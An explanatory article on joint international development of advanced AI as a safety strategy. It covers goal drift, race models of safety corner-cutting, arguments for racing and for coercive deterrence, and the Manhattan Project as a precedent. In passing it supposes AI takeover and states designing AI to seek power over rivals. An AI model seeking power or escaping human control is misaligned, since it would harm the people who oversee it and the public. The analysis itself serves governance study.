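# Joint development of advanced AI as a safety strategy, and how shared goals drift

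## What joint AI development means and how goals drift

Joint development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a proposed safety strategy in which several governments or companies would pool money, people and computing equipment, build the technology under common rules, and commit in advance to its purpose. Most supporters have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all economically useful mental work at least as well as people. Some definitions are stricter. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) reserves the term for systems that also do the work more cheaply than people.

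As of December 2026, a few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are building frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) in competition with one another rather than through any such project. AI does a growing share of the research that goes into the next models. If the pace of human researchers no longer limits that research, it could speed up beyond anyone's ability to oversee it.

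### Three ways to build advanced AI

AI developers currently compete, and because each gains by finishing first, all of them are tempted to spend less on safety. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that every company and country is under strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The statement is testimony and doesn't measure that pressure, and a company in a hurry has some reason to blame its rivals. Still, the signatories asked for the means to slow down together, which suggests they didn't think their own employers could simply do so alone.

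In coercive development, one party builds the technology and stops others from doing so by threat, sabotage or denial of supplies. The US government practises a mild form of this. It bans sales of the most advanced American AI chips to China, and on 16 November 2026 it moved to stop Chinese companies from getting round the ban by renting the chips in data centres in third countries. Under the new rule, overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must identify their end users, and chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need further licences (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quoted the rule's aim, which is to hinder companies based in "countries of concern" from using American chips "to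 train advanced SI models", where SI stands for super intelligence. The example fits loosely, since private companies build the technology and the government only restricts supplies.

A recent example of joint development is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research laboratory. Seven countries (Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland) and the European Commission launched it on 2 December 2026. According to the French presidency's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), it starts with more than €1 billion, and private founders, including the chipmaker AMD, have committed €800 million over five years. The participating countries plan to give it 100 million hours of processor time a year, roughly what 11,400 graphics processors deliver running day and night. Work should begin in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's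 *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

In practice the three ways mix. EFAI is a joint project among its members, but it competes with everyone else. At the close of a Paris conference of political and business leaders that same week, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, declared that "we can win this race", as Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* reported. Coercion can also help bring about a joint project. According to Forethought, other countries might draw the United States into one by threatening to withhold chipmaking machines, or by threatening cyber attacks, strikes on data centres or even war, if it went ahead alone. The word "joint" therefore describes only how members deal with one another, not how they deal with outsiders, so a joint project may leave the race as fierce as it was.

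### Degrees of cooperation

People who call for "a CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory, can mean different things. Some mean only sharing safety research. Chatham House, a London policy institute, has examined a version in which a public international body would test companies' models and supply benchmarks and auditing tools. It judged that such a body would be unlikely to control the most capable systems, and would therefore depend on what the companies chose to tell it. Its members would learn more about the dangers, but the companies would still build the systems at whatever pace they chose.

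Agreeing on limits goes further, because each party keeps its own laboratory and models but promises to observe limits on speed, size or use. *Pacing the Frontier* calls for the groundwork for such agreements. It says the world lacks the technical and governance tools to set the pace of automated AI research, and it asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them, without proposing that the signatories merge their laboratories.

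Pooling resources is different again, and the term covers two arrangements. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a European Union funding agency, buys supercomputers with European and national money. Canada became a member on 30 October 2026 (EuroHPC JU, *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking*, 2026). Researchers in member states can use the machines for their own projects, so the members share equipment without having to agree on one thing to build with it. EFAI puts the pooled resources into a single laboratory, which makes it a joint project in the full sense.

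Countries usually pool AI resources to gain scale. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) starts from the premise that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone. But pooling may not close the gap. EuroHPC has 14 supercomputers and a total budget of €8.2 billion, yet in TechSpot's *Europe and Canada team up in AI computing alliance* (2026), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace doubted that any cooperation would help without massive construction, as long as the United States is building gigawatt-scale computing clusters.

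The furthest degree is an exclusive project, whose members forbid the same work outside it. In Forethought's version, members agree to "ban all frontier training runs outside of the project", a training run being the long computation that produces a model. This is probably the largest step on the scale for safety. Because members have closed their other programmes, the project can pause without losing ground to competitors, provided that non-members are well behind. But a single body then holds whatever power the technology brings, and Forethought counts that concentration among its main hesitations about the idea. The body's purpose also matters much more, because no second project could compensate if the first drifted from its goals.

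### Shared purpose and goal drift

A shared purpose is the aim the parties have agreed on, usually in a treaty, charter or founding statement. In Forethought's proposal, for example, the project's purpose is to build advanced AI "for the benefit of all humanity" and to prevent destructive or destabilising uses of it. Goal drift occurs when what an organisation pursues gradually moves away from its stated purpose, whether or not the wording changes.

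Under this definition, drift may or may not be bad. Most management scholars who write about mission drift imply that it is a fault. *Anchors Aweigh* (Grimes, Williams and Zhao, 2019) contrasts this view with research holding that organisations in complex, changing environments must sometimes act inconsistently to survive. Writing for investors, Grimes (2019) said more bluntly that mission drift can be good or bad. For an ordinary firm, survival is a fair test of whether a departure from plan worked, but a project founded to keep a technology safe can survive and grow rich and still have failed at that purpose.

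Joint projects also seldom have a single purpose. The founders of EFAI want to keep scientific talent in Europe, practise open science, give rise to new companies and strengthen European sovereignty. If the laboratory kept its best results secret so that European start-ups could profit from them, it would help new companies at the expense of open science, and the members could argue for years about whether its goals had drifted. Some disputes about drift have no answer unless the founders rank their aims at the start.

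A purpose can lose its wording, the practice behind it, the people who held it, and the conditions in which it made sense. To see how each loss could happen, suppose that three countries set up a laboratory to build advanced AI. One pays 60% of the budget and the others 20% each. A safety clause in their charter bars the laboratory from releasing a model until teams from all three countries have tested it for twelve weeks. Nobody ever proposes giving up the aim of safe release.

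Shared goals can drift when a charter is reworded. In the fourth year, a lawyer redrafts the charter so that another country can join. "All three countries" no longer fits, so she writes "appropriate testing by the members" instead. The board passes forty pages of amendments in an afternoon. Every delegate takes the new phrase to mean what the old one meant, and at first the board applies it that way. But a later board can release a model after two weeks of testing without breaking the rules.

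**Practice.** The charter might equally stay the same while the partners' habits change. The largest partner's parliament wants results before each budget vote. A month of delay costs that partner three times as much as either of the others, so its delegates press hardest. One autumn the board releases a model after ten weeks of testing, skipping the last two because they seldom turn anything up. Nothing bad happens, and the next exception is for six weeks. Some years later the teams are testing models that the public already uses. *Under the radar* (2022), a paper on institutional drift, offers a general theory of such change, in which people come to tolerate small deviations in one another's practice and so unintentionally transform an institution.

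Goals can drift as staff turn over. If 15% of the staff leave each year, about 44% of the founding employees remain after five years and about 20% after ten. The founders knew why the clause required twelve weeks of testing, because they had watched a model fail in the ninth. Their successors, most of them from the country that pays most, have read the clause but never heard the reason for it. They may follow it in quiet times, but when a minister asks why testing should not be cut to four weeks, they have little to say.

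**Conditions.** Wording, practice and people might all stay the same while conditions outside the project change. The founders assumed that their laboratory was years ahead, so a twelve-week delay would keep a dangerous model out of everyone's hands. Ten years later, a company outside the project releases equally capable models every month. The three teams still test faithfully, but their work hardly makes the public safer. Political scientists often reserve the word "drift" for this case, in which rules stay the same while their surroundings change. Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015), in *Drift and conversion*, treat it as one of the "hidden faces of institutional change".

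Voting rules only partly protect the three partners. Under weighted voting, where votes are proportional to funding, the 60% partner can win every simple-majority vote alone. Requiring a two-thirds supermajority prevents this, because the large partner then needs the support of one of the small ones. But either rule applies only to questions that are put to a vote, and the board in the example voted on a redraft and an exception, never on the aim. A supermajority rule can also do harm when conditions change and the partners need new terms, because a minority can hold them to the old ones. Even with equal votes, the small partners would still depend on the largest, which could leave and take 60% of the budget with it.

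### Drift and open change

Partners may change their minds. In an open change, someone presents a new aim as new, the members know what they are voting on, opponents can record their dissent, and a member that loses the vote can leave. Forethought's draft treaty includes one occasion for such a change. Its first terms are interim, and the members must set definitive ones within five years of AGI's arrival or in 2045, whichever comes sooner.

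An open change may have no better results than drift. Three countries could vote openly to abolish testing, while habit could leave them with stricter tests than the charter demands. But drift changes the project without the partners' consent. A partner that joined for the safety clause, and would have left if it were repealed, never gets a clear occasion to leave, so it keeps paying its 20% towards something it would have refused at the start. Drift is slow, but Mahoney and Thelen argue in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* that gradual changes can be of great significance in their own right.

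Some cases fall in between. The 60% partner might announce that it will leave unless the others amend the charter, and the others might then vote for the amendment. The procedure would be open, but the others would have agreed under pressure. Judging such a case requires knowing who pressured whom, as well as how the partners voted.

Four questions make it possible to compare undertakings as unlike as a wartime weapons programme, a satellite network and an AI company:

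1. What was the purpose? The founding text gives part of the answer. Early budgets and decisions give the rest, especially where the text lists several aims.
2. Who could change it? This covers the formal voting rule and also anyone able to withhold money, staff or equipment.
3. What pressure did it meet? A rival, a war, a cost overrun or an impatient investor can each push a project off its course.
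4. What happened? Wording, practice, people and conditions need separate answers, because a project can keep its charter to the letter and lose everything else.

Hindsight makes the last of these harder than it looks. Anyone who knows that a project ended badly will find an early compromise to blame, even though other projects made the same compromise without harm. The opposite mistake is to credit safeguards with preserving a project's purpose when they were never seriously tested.

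## Why a joint project might be safer than a race

Much of the case for joint development rests on the claim that a race tempts developers to cut corners on safety. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version in *AI & Society*, 2016) presents this claim as a small mathematical model. The model is useful because it separates the conditions that make a race dangerous, though it is far too simple to forecast anything. A joint project could change at least two of those conditions.

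### The race model

Suppose n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

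A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival winning. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Complete safety lowers a team's score by one point, so when the maximum μ is large, differences in skill outweigh anything a team could gain by taking risks. But if μ is small, a mediocre team can win by being reckless. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, interprets μ as the difficulty of developing the technology relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

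In the simplest version of the model, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. This is plausible because a laboratory can know its budget and staff without knowing how hard the problem is. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Because the teams are all in the same position, they choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

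Now let one team reduce its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its score goes up by ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. If it wins, it can expect s. If a rival wins, it can expect s(1 − e). Winning is therefore worth se more than losing, and the expected gain from cutting the corner is εse/μ. The cost is that the team's own AI is now more likely, by ε, to cause a disaster. But this matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in n, so the expected cost is ε/n. The team goes on cutting until gain and cost are equal:

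se/μ = 1/n, and therefore s = μ/(ne).

Safety cannot exceed 1, so every team takes full precautions whenever μ is at least ne. Otherwise, the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(ne).

A race with more teams is more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to face the results of its own carelessness. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount whether it has one rival or four. But a team with one equal rival wins half the time, while a team with four wins only a fifth of the time.

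### What merging and a shared purpose change

With μ set at 1, the formula gives these results:

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Safety (s) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.625 | 37.5% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

Merging five hostile teams into two lowers the risk from 80% to 50%. If the two teams then share enough of a purpose that each minds the other's success half as much, the risk disappears. Armstrong and colleagues recommend both steps. They call merging the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams and list "merging into joint projects or agreeing to common aims" among the ways to reduce enmity.

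The zero risk in the last row is fragile, because two teams with e = 0.5 are exactly at the edge of the safe region. If their goals drift apart and enmity rises to 0.8, the risk goes back to 37.5%. The risk rises fastest at first. Increasing enmity from 0.5 to 0.6 adds almost 17 percentage points, while increasing it from 0.9 to 1 adds fewer than six. Even slight distrust may therefore undo much of the safety the partners gained from their agreement. This applies to partners who still run separate teams or could go back to doing so. Once they have fully merged, a quarrel restarts the race only if one of them can leave and build AI alone.

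Two teams with e = 0.5 could merge most easily, but they already take full precautions, so merging them gains nothing. Merging helps most between enemies, who are the least likely to agree to it.

A partial merger can increase the risk. Five teams with e = 0.3 run a risk of 33%. If they form two blocs, and each comes to see the other's victory as a catastrophe, n falls to 2 but e rises to 1, and the risk rises to 50%. This might happen if a coalition unites its members by giving them a common enemy.

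Raising μ would also help, and doubling it does as much good as halving the number of teams. Safety measures that slow a team down less have the same effect in the formula as a higher μ. Armstrong and colleagues thought that people could do little to change μ, since the technology largely determines how much a team gains by taking risks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are more hopeful. They point out that no state wants its rivals to lose control of their AI, so each has reason to share what it learns about safety. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rivals could likewise share AI safety methods without merging their laboratories.

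### Knowing about rivals

The most surprising result in the 2013 paper is that information about capabilities can increase the risk. For two teams with μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is zero if neither team knows either team's capability. By the paper's formulas, it is 41.7% if both teams know both capabilities and 55.6% if each knows only its own.

A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk the weaker it is. In this example, a team with capability 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.6, while one with capability 0.3 chooses 0.2. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead, Δ. To overtake, the second team must cut its safety to Δ below the leader's, which is worth doing only if the leader's safety is above Δ/e. The leader's highest safety level that gives the second team no reason to overtake is therefore Δ/e. At e = 0.5, a lead of 0.1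 allows a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% risk of disaster.

Rivals who share progress reports but keep competing could therefore make their race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy, the obvious remedy, also makes it harder to build the trust that any agreement depends on. They also found an exception to the rule that more teams mean more risk. When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill, adding teams lowers the risk, because a less skilled team that takes risks is then less likely to win.

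### Later models

In the 2013 model, teams choose once and cannot react to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research or public institutions, rises at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms face a chance of a disaster that would end all their profits. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can sustain one in which the leader pauses to let safety catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, both outcomes are possible.

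Separate, selfish firms can sometimes restrain themselves without a joint project. Diplomacy looks most useful in the middle range, where the same two firms could race or pause depending on what each expects the other to do. But the firms in this model count only their own lost profits, so a danger too small to slow them down could still be far too large for everyone else to accept.

Fudenberg and Koh also reach the opposite result about information. If a firm can hide its newest systems until it releases them, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. The two results are compatible because teams that move once can use knowledge of a rival only to decide when to gamble, while teams in a long contest can also use it to catch each other cheating. AI companies watch and respond to one another month by month, so the long contest seems closer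 to their situation.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate the size of these effects. It models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing laboratories complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they follow a common rule that serves their joint interest, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. The delay helps because safety knowledge accumulates. A year of ordinary safety research in the model cuts the danger at every later stage to roughly a third. Adding laboratories increases total risk in the cases Gan calculated, as it does in most versions of the 2013 model.

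These figures illustrate an argument rather than forecast what will happen. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan adjusted the strength of commercial competition until the laboratories chose to race at the assumed speed. The benefit of delay also depends on what people do with the time. If safety researchers learned nothing, going slowly could prolong exposure to dangerous systems.

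The laboratories in Gan's model hurry because each wants the commercial prize and each bears only part of the danger that its own speed adds. The contest for the prize accounts for 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and coordination, averaged over the order in which Gan removes the two incentives. That share falls to 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. An agreement to share profits would address only the contest for the prize. Both incentives would vanish if every laboratory published its findings immediately, because all would be working from one shared frontier, but real companies publish late and keep some research to themselves.

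However, the common rule does not require a merger. In this model, separate laboratories would do just as well if they kept to an enforceable speed limit, and the 2026 calls for common limits rely on that. If only one laboratory slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way and much of the benefit is lost. The argument for a joint project therefore depends on enforcement. A company can break an agreement quickly if it keeps its own chips and researchers, but it would have to rebuild first if it had handed them over to the project.

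*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some evidence about how people behave in a race. Pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the game would last. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and more immediate reward, but added to a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Early habits, the opponent's conduct and fear of falling behind all contributed to unsafe choices, which the players' appetite for risk alone could not explain. However, each volunteer's risk was private, whereas an AI disaster would also harm people who never chose to take part in the race.

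### Objections to a joint project

In the 2013 model, a lone team has no reason to skimp on safety, so it chooses complete safety, which always works. Real engineers can take every precaution they know of and still fail. Suppose any project has a 10% chance of failing however careful it is. The total risk would then be 82% with five hostile teams and 10% with a single team, which is still a strong argument for merging. But the risk with two friendly teams would also be 10%. If bureaucracy raised the risk of their joint project to 15%, merging would do harm.

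Forethought favours an international project but warns that bureaucracy could cause the project to fall behind competitors or make errors that lead to an AI takeover. It adds that having more participants could make the project's secrets harder to protect.

A joint project might also spread one mistake everywhere. If all the members use the same model, a flaw that its testers miss affects them all at once, and no rival system of a different design exists that could help reveal or contain it. One reply is that a race offers no second chance either, since only the winner's safety counts in the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues. This reply depends on the winner taking everything. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that being slightly ahead would give anyone such power. If they are right, variety has some protective value, and a race is also less desperate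 than the 2013 model assumed, which weakens the original argument for merging.

Perhaps the gravest worry about a joint project is that it would concentrate power. Forethought argues that a coalition is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single country, because each member fears domination by the others and will demand checks. It also argues that few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so one who did would probably be outnumbered. A race could leave the winner with similar power and no partners. A joint project is therefore safer in this respect, provided that the weaker members can actually stop the strongest one, which their fear of it does not guarantee.

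It is harder to judge whether slowness is a drawback, since going slowly is much of the purpose. But a project with a close competitor may lose to people who take fewer precautions, and a project without competitors might soon have some. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. They also cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, including several programmes led by people who dismissed safety concerns.

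Pooling money could speed up the technology that the partners want to approach with care. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) models laboratories that share computing power and other resources, and finds that their cooperation raises total expected damage unless someone charges them for the acceleration. Forethought accepts that its proposed project could speed up development, since it would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than otherwise, but the author would "gladly trade earlier-AGI for the developers having more control over AGI development".

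Accepting faster development now in exchange for the ability to pause later makes sense if most of the danger comes late. Gan's calibration assumes that three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months of an 18-month race, so the ability to pause then would be worth more than the same delay at the beginning. But the acceleration comes at once, and the partners benefit only if the project is still willing to stop years later, when its staff, members and finances may all have changed.

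### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion from the same dangers. He wrote in 2024 that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He also made a safety argument, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" because the leader can spend part of the lead on extra alignment work. The 2013 model partly supports him. When capabilities are public, a leader's safety is Δ/e, so a larger lead does increase safety. But leads in that model arise by chance, whereas a real country has to hurry to gain one, and its rival may hurry in response.

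According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the argument for racing assumes that AGI is feasible soon and would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage (enough power to dominate everyone else). It also assumes that national security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some rival is racing or likely to start. Supporters can add that alignment researchers learn most from the most capable systems, so slowing the development of those systems would also slow safety research.

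The two philosophers reply that speed also shortens the time for study. If a race doubles the pace, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Legislation and diplomacy don't speed up at all. A lead is also hard to keep. In 2025, they judged that AI companies could not prevent a determined state from stealing their models, and a country about to lose the race would have strong reasons to try sabotage.

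They summarise the dispute with payoffs for two countries, which they revise as the argument proceeds:

| Outcome | Racers' view | With the dangers of a race | With doubts about dominance | With gains from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| One races: payoff to the racer | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| One races: payoff to the other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

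Only the order of the numbers is meant to matter. The racers' view is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The last column is a stag hunt, in which each prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing has already stopped being the dominant choice in the fourth column. This is true only of strict dominance, because a country in that column still never does worse by racing and sometimes does better. Their conclusion therefore depends on the final step, to the last column, which requires cooperation to bring real benefits of its own.

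Even in the stag hunt, a country that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. If the payoffs were exact, holding back would be the better choice only if the chance that the rival also holds back were above one third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what to do about a rival that is certain to race, because they think no rival is certain to. Rendall and colleagues found in October 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and warned that American talk of a race could provoke one. The claim that rivals are not certain to race is weaker for companies, whose employees describe strong pressure not to slow down alone.

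### The case for coercion

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think that an unrestrained race would be disastrous, but they don't expect goodwill to prevent it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They warn that AI could "rupture the balance of power and raise the odds of great-power conflict". In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, they recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might again "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid losing to an adversary. In the 2013 model, such officials have an enmity close to 1. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post about the paper, Hendrycks wrote that voluntary industry pauses "cannot change this reality".

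*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes an alternative, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Any state that tried to dominate the others through AI would expect them to sabotage its project, first covertly, then through open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by striking its data centres. States would also keep dangerous capabilities away from rogue actors and strengthen their own economies and armed forces. Under MAIM, unlike plain coercive development, each state can stop any other.

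Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that MAIM could buy time, but they doubt that the threat of sabotage would last. Sabotage doesn't stop people from improving algorithms, and better algorithms could eventually make large, visible data centres unnecessary. If states learned to protect their projects against hackers, rivals could sabotage them only with missiles. A government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that a forbidden model was inside. States would also want AI that was good at defeating rivals, which would give designers a reason to encourage the power-seeking that safety researchers are trying to remove. The two philosophers leave open whether states should attempt deterrence, but they consider cooperation the more robust choice.

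Eric Drexler makes a milder version of this argument in *Coercive Cooperation* (2025), where he says that pressure can push an adversary into an arrangement that benefits both sides. In his illustrative payoffs, each side gets 95 from mutual security, while a side that achieves domination gets 100 and the loser gets −100. Winning is therefore only 5 better than cooperating, while losing is 195 worse. With these payoffs, states compete mainly out of fear and because they don't believe mutual security is possible. Drexler thinks advanced AI could make it possible by designing defensive weapons and inspection methods that reveal what matters without exposing every secret.

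Drexler prefers warnings to threats, a distinction he takes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A threat is a promise to punish, and carrying it out may badly hurt the punisher. A warning describes what will happen anyway, for instance that an uncontrolled arms race may destroy both sides. Warnings are less provocative and require less proof of resolve. But the scheme depends on defensive technology that doesn't yet exist, and Drexler accepts that AI able to intervene everywhere "immediately suggests dystopian prospects".

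Anyone who tries to control AI in the name of safety, by any route, is likely to meet resistance. Ngo's *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), written while he worked at OpenAI, described the AI safety community as "structurally power-seeking", meaning that its members tend to act in ways that increase their power, whatever their motives, such as by raising money, gaining influence in government and keeping models secret. Outsiders cannot easily check those motives, so they judge these actions by their effect on the balance of power and push back. Ngo said the results included public attacks on secrecy and the rise of a movement for faster, open AI. He expected the struggles to intensify as more people realised how valuable control over AI was.

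An exclusive joint project would gather more power than anything on his list. By his reasoning, a charter promising to benefit humanity would not reassure the countries and companies left outside, and those with the means might build rival projects, raising both n and e again. Ngo recommends working more on legitimacy, including ways to keep power from becoming too concentrated, and worrying less about a plan that "ensures" success. For a joint project, legitimacy would probably mean admitting more countries, including some that its founders distrust. Each new member would mean one fewer rival outside, but also another government to satisfy and another place from which the project's models could leak.

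## The atomic bomb project and the 1946 plan for international control

From 1943 the United States, Britain and Canada pooled their work to build the atomic bomb before Germany, and they succeeded. In 1946 the US government proposed a much larger joint project, which never began. An international body would have owned and run every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, so that countries would have no reason to race one another.

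### The wartime partnership

By the start of the Second World War, physicists around the world knew that an atomic bomb was possible in theory. Britain was the first country to start a concerted programme, according to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), a history that looks for lessons about AI and other new technologies. But Britain had more pressing uses for its resources, so it eventually paused the programme and moved its experts to the American one, the Manhattan Project, in which Britain was a junior partner.

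President Franklin Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill settled the terms on 19 August 1943, in a one-page agreement reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943). Their countries would never use the bomb against each other, and neither would use it against anyone else, or tell anyone else about it, without the other's consent. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and one Canadian would agree the programme of work and allocate scarce materials. Scientists working on the same problems would exchange information fully, but the committee would have to approve special arrangements for sharing information about building and running large plants. Because the United States was paying most of the cost, its president would decide what commercial benefits Britain could have after the war.

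The two leaders gave their purpose as "our common safety in the present War" and did not name Germany. They set no expiry date and no procedure for leaving, and only the commercial clause covered peacetime.

### Carrying on without a German bomb

Some of the scientists worked on the bomb only because of Germany. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had left his wife and family in Poland, went to the project's laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, in 1944. He believed the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. That November, an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that German bomb research was still at an early stage.

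Rotblat left the project at the end of the year. He was the only scientist to do so for moral reasons, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*. In another interview, summarised by Digital Commonwealth, he recalled that the American authorities nearly blocked his departure and told him not to discuss his reasons with anyone. His colleagues therefore had little chance to argue about them.

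CERN Courier reports that few people at Los Alamos questioned whether to continue, although Germany was close to defeat and it was common knowledge there that Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team without rivals has no reason to hurry. The Manhattan Project had lost its only serious rival, but its staff were still rushing. The war was still going on, and a weapon that could end it was worth having quickly, but Rotblat had come to New Mexico for a different purpose.

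The two governments had never limited themselves to Rotblat's purpose. In September 1944, two months before the Strasbourg discovery, Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and initialled a short note. They wrote that a finished bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese", according to the copy that Churchill enclosed with *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)* the following year. Rotblat came to suspect that stopping Hitler might not have been the aim. The documents don't establish that, but they suggest that the scientists and the governments had agreed on a task without agreeing on its purpose, a difference that had no practical effect while Germany seemed dangerous.

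In June 1945, a month after Germany surrendered, a committee of project scientists in Chicago chaired by the physicist James Franck urged the government not to attack Japan without warning, and to demonstrate the bomb first in an uninhabited place. In what became known as the Franck Report, they argued that a surprise attack would make later agreement on control harder and set off an arms race. The senior scientists who advised the government replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. The Quebec Agreement required Britain's consent to use the bomb but gave the scientists no say. Britain formally consented in July, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

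### How Britain lost access

In *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum from the 1950s, Arneson wrote that the Quebec Agreement's "sole object" was to finish the bomb quickly for the safety of both countries in wartime. After the war, the partners wanted different things. Britain planned its own production programme and needed American industrial knowledge for it.

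On paper, Britain had a strong claim. Roosevelt had promised at Hyde Park that full military and commercial collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat until both governments agreed to end it. But he died in April 1945, and American officials had no authenticated copy of the note, so the Secretary of War had to ask the British for a photograph of their copy. Zaidi and Dafoe write that Roosevelt's successor, Harry Truman, did not know about the promise and ignored it when he found out.

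In November 1945 Truman signed a new promise of "full and effective cooperation" with Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, and his Canadian counterpart. Within months Truman and Attlee were disputing what the phrase meant. Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own wartime work for the common effort and was now entitled to American help with its plants. Truman replied that the words covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed. According to Arneson, American negotiators also feared a new agreement would compromise the United Nations talks on international control, and were uneasy about plutonium reactors in a country as exposed as Britain.

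Congress then wrote the refusal into law. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), which Truman signed in August, banned exports of fissionable material (the uranium or plutonium that can fuel a bomb) and put off sharing industrial information until "effective and enforceable safeguards" against destructive use could be devised. It made no exception for Britain. Sharing had already stalled by April, although the Act is often described as the moment when the United States cut its partner off. The Act made the stalemate much harder to undo.

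Britain still had uranium to bargain with. Under an interim deal in July 1946, the two countries split new ore equally, and stocks piled up in Britain while American plants ran short. In January 1948 the three governments replaced the Quebec Agreement with a looser arrangement that gave the United States most of the ore. In return, Britain got exchanges of information in nine fields, as far as American law allowed. It also lost the right to be asked before the United States used the bomb. *Public Law 235* slightly relaxed the rules on passing data to other nations (U.S. Congress, 1951). Britain tested its own bomb in October 1952.

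A shared enemy had held the partnership together. Once such an enemy is gone, a partner that has given up its own programme depends on promises. Britain had skilled people and a signed agreement, but the uranium ore seems to have influenced the Americans more than either.

### Why inspection was not enough

The plan for international control began with an idea from the Danish physicist Niels Bohr. In 1944 he urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and negotiate joint control before an arms race began. In the Hyde Park note, they rejected the suggestion of telling the world about the bomb. The idea of international control became respectable after Hiroshima, and in January 1946 the US Secretary of State appointed a committee under Dean Acheson to study it.

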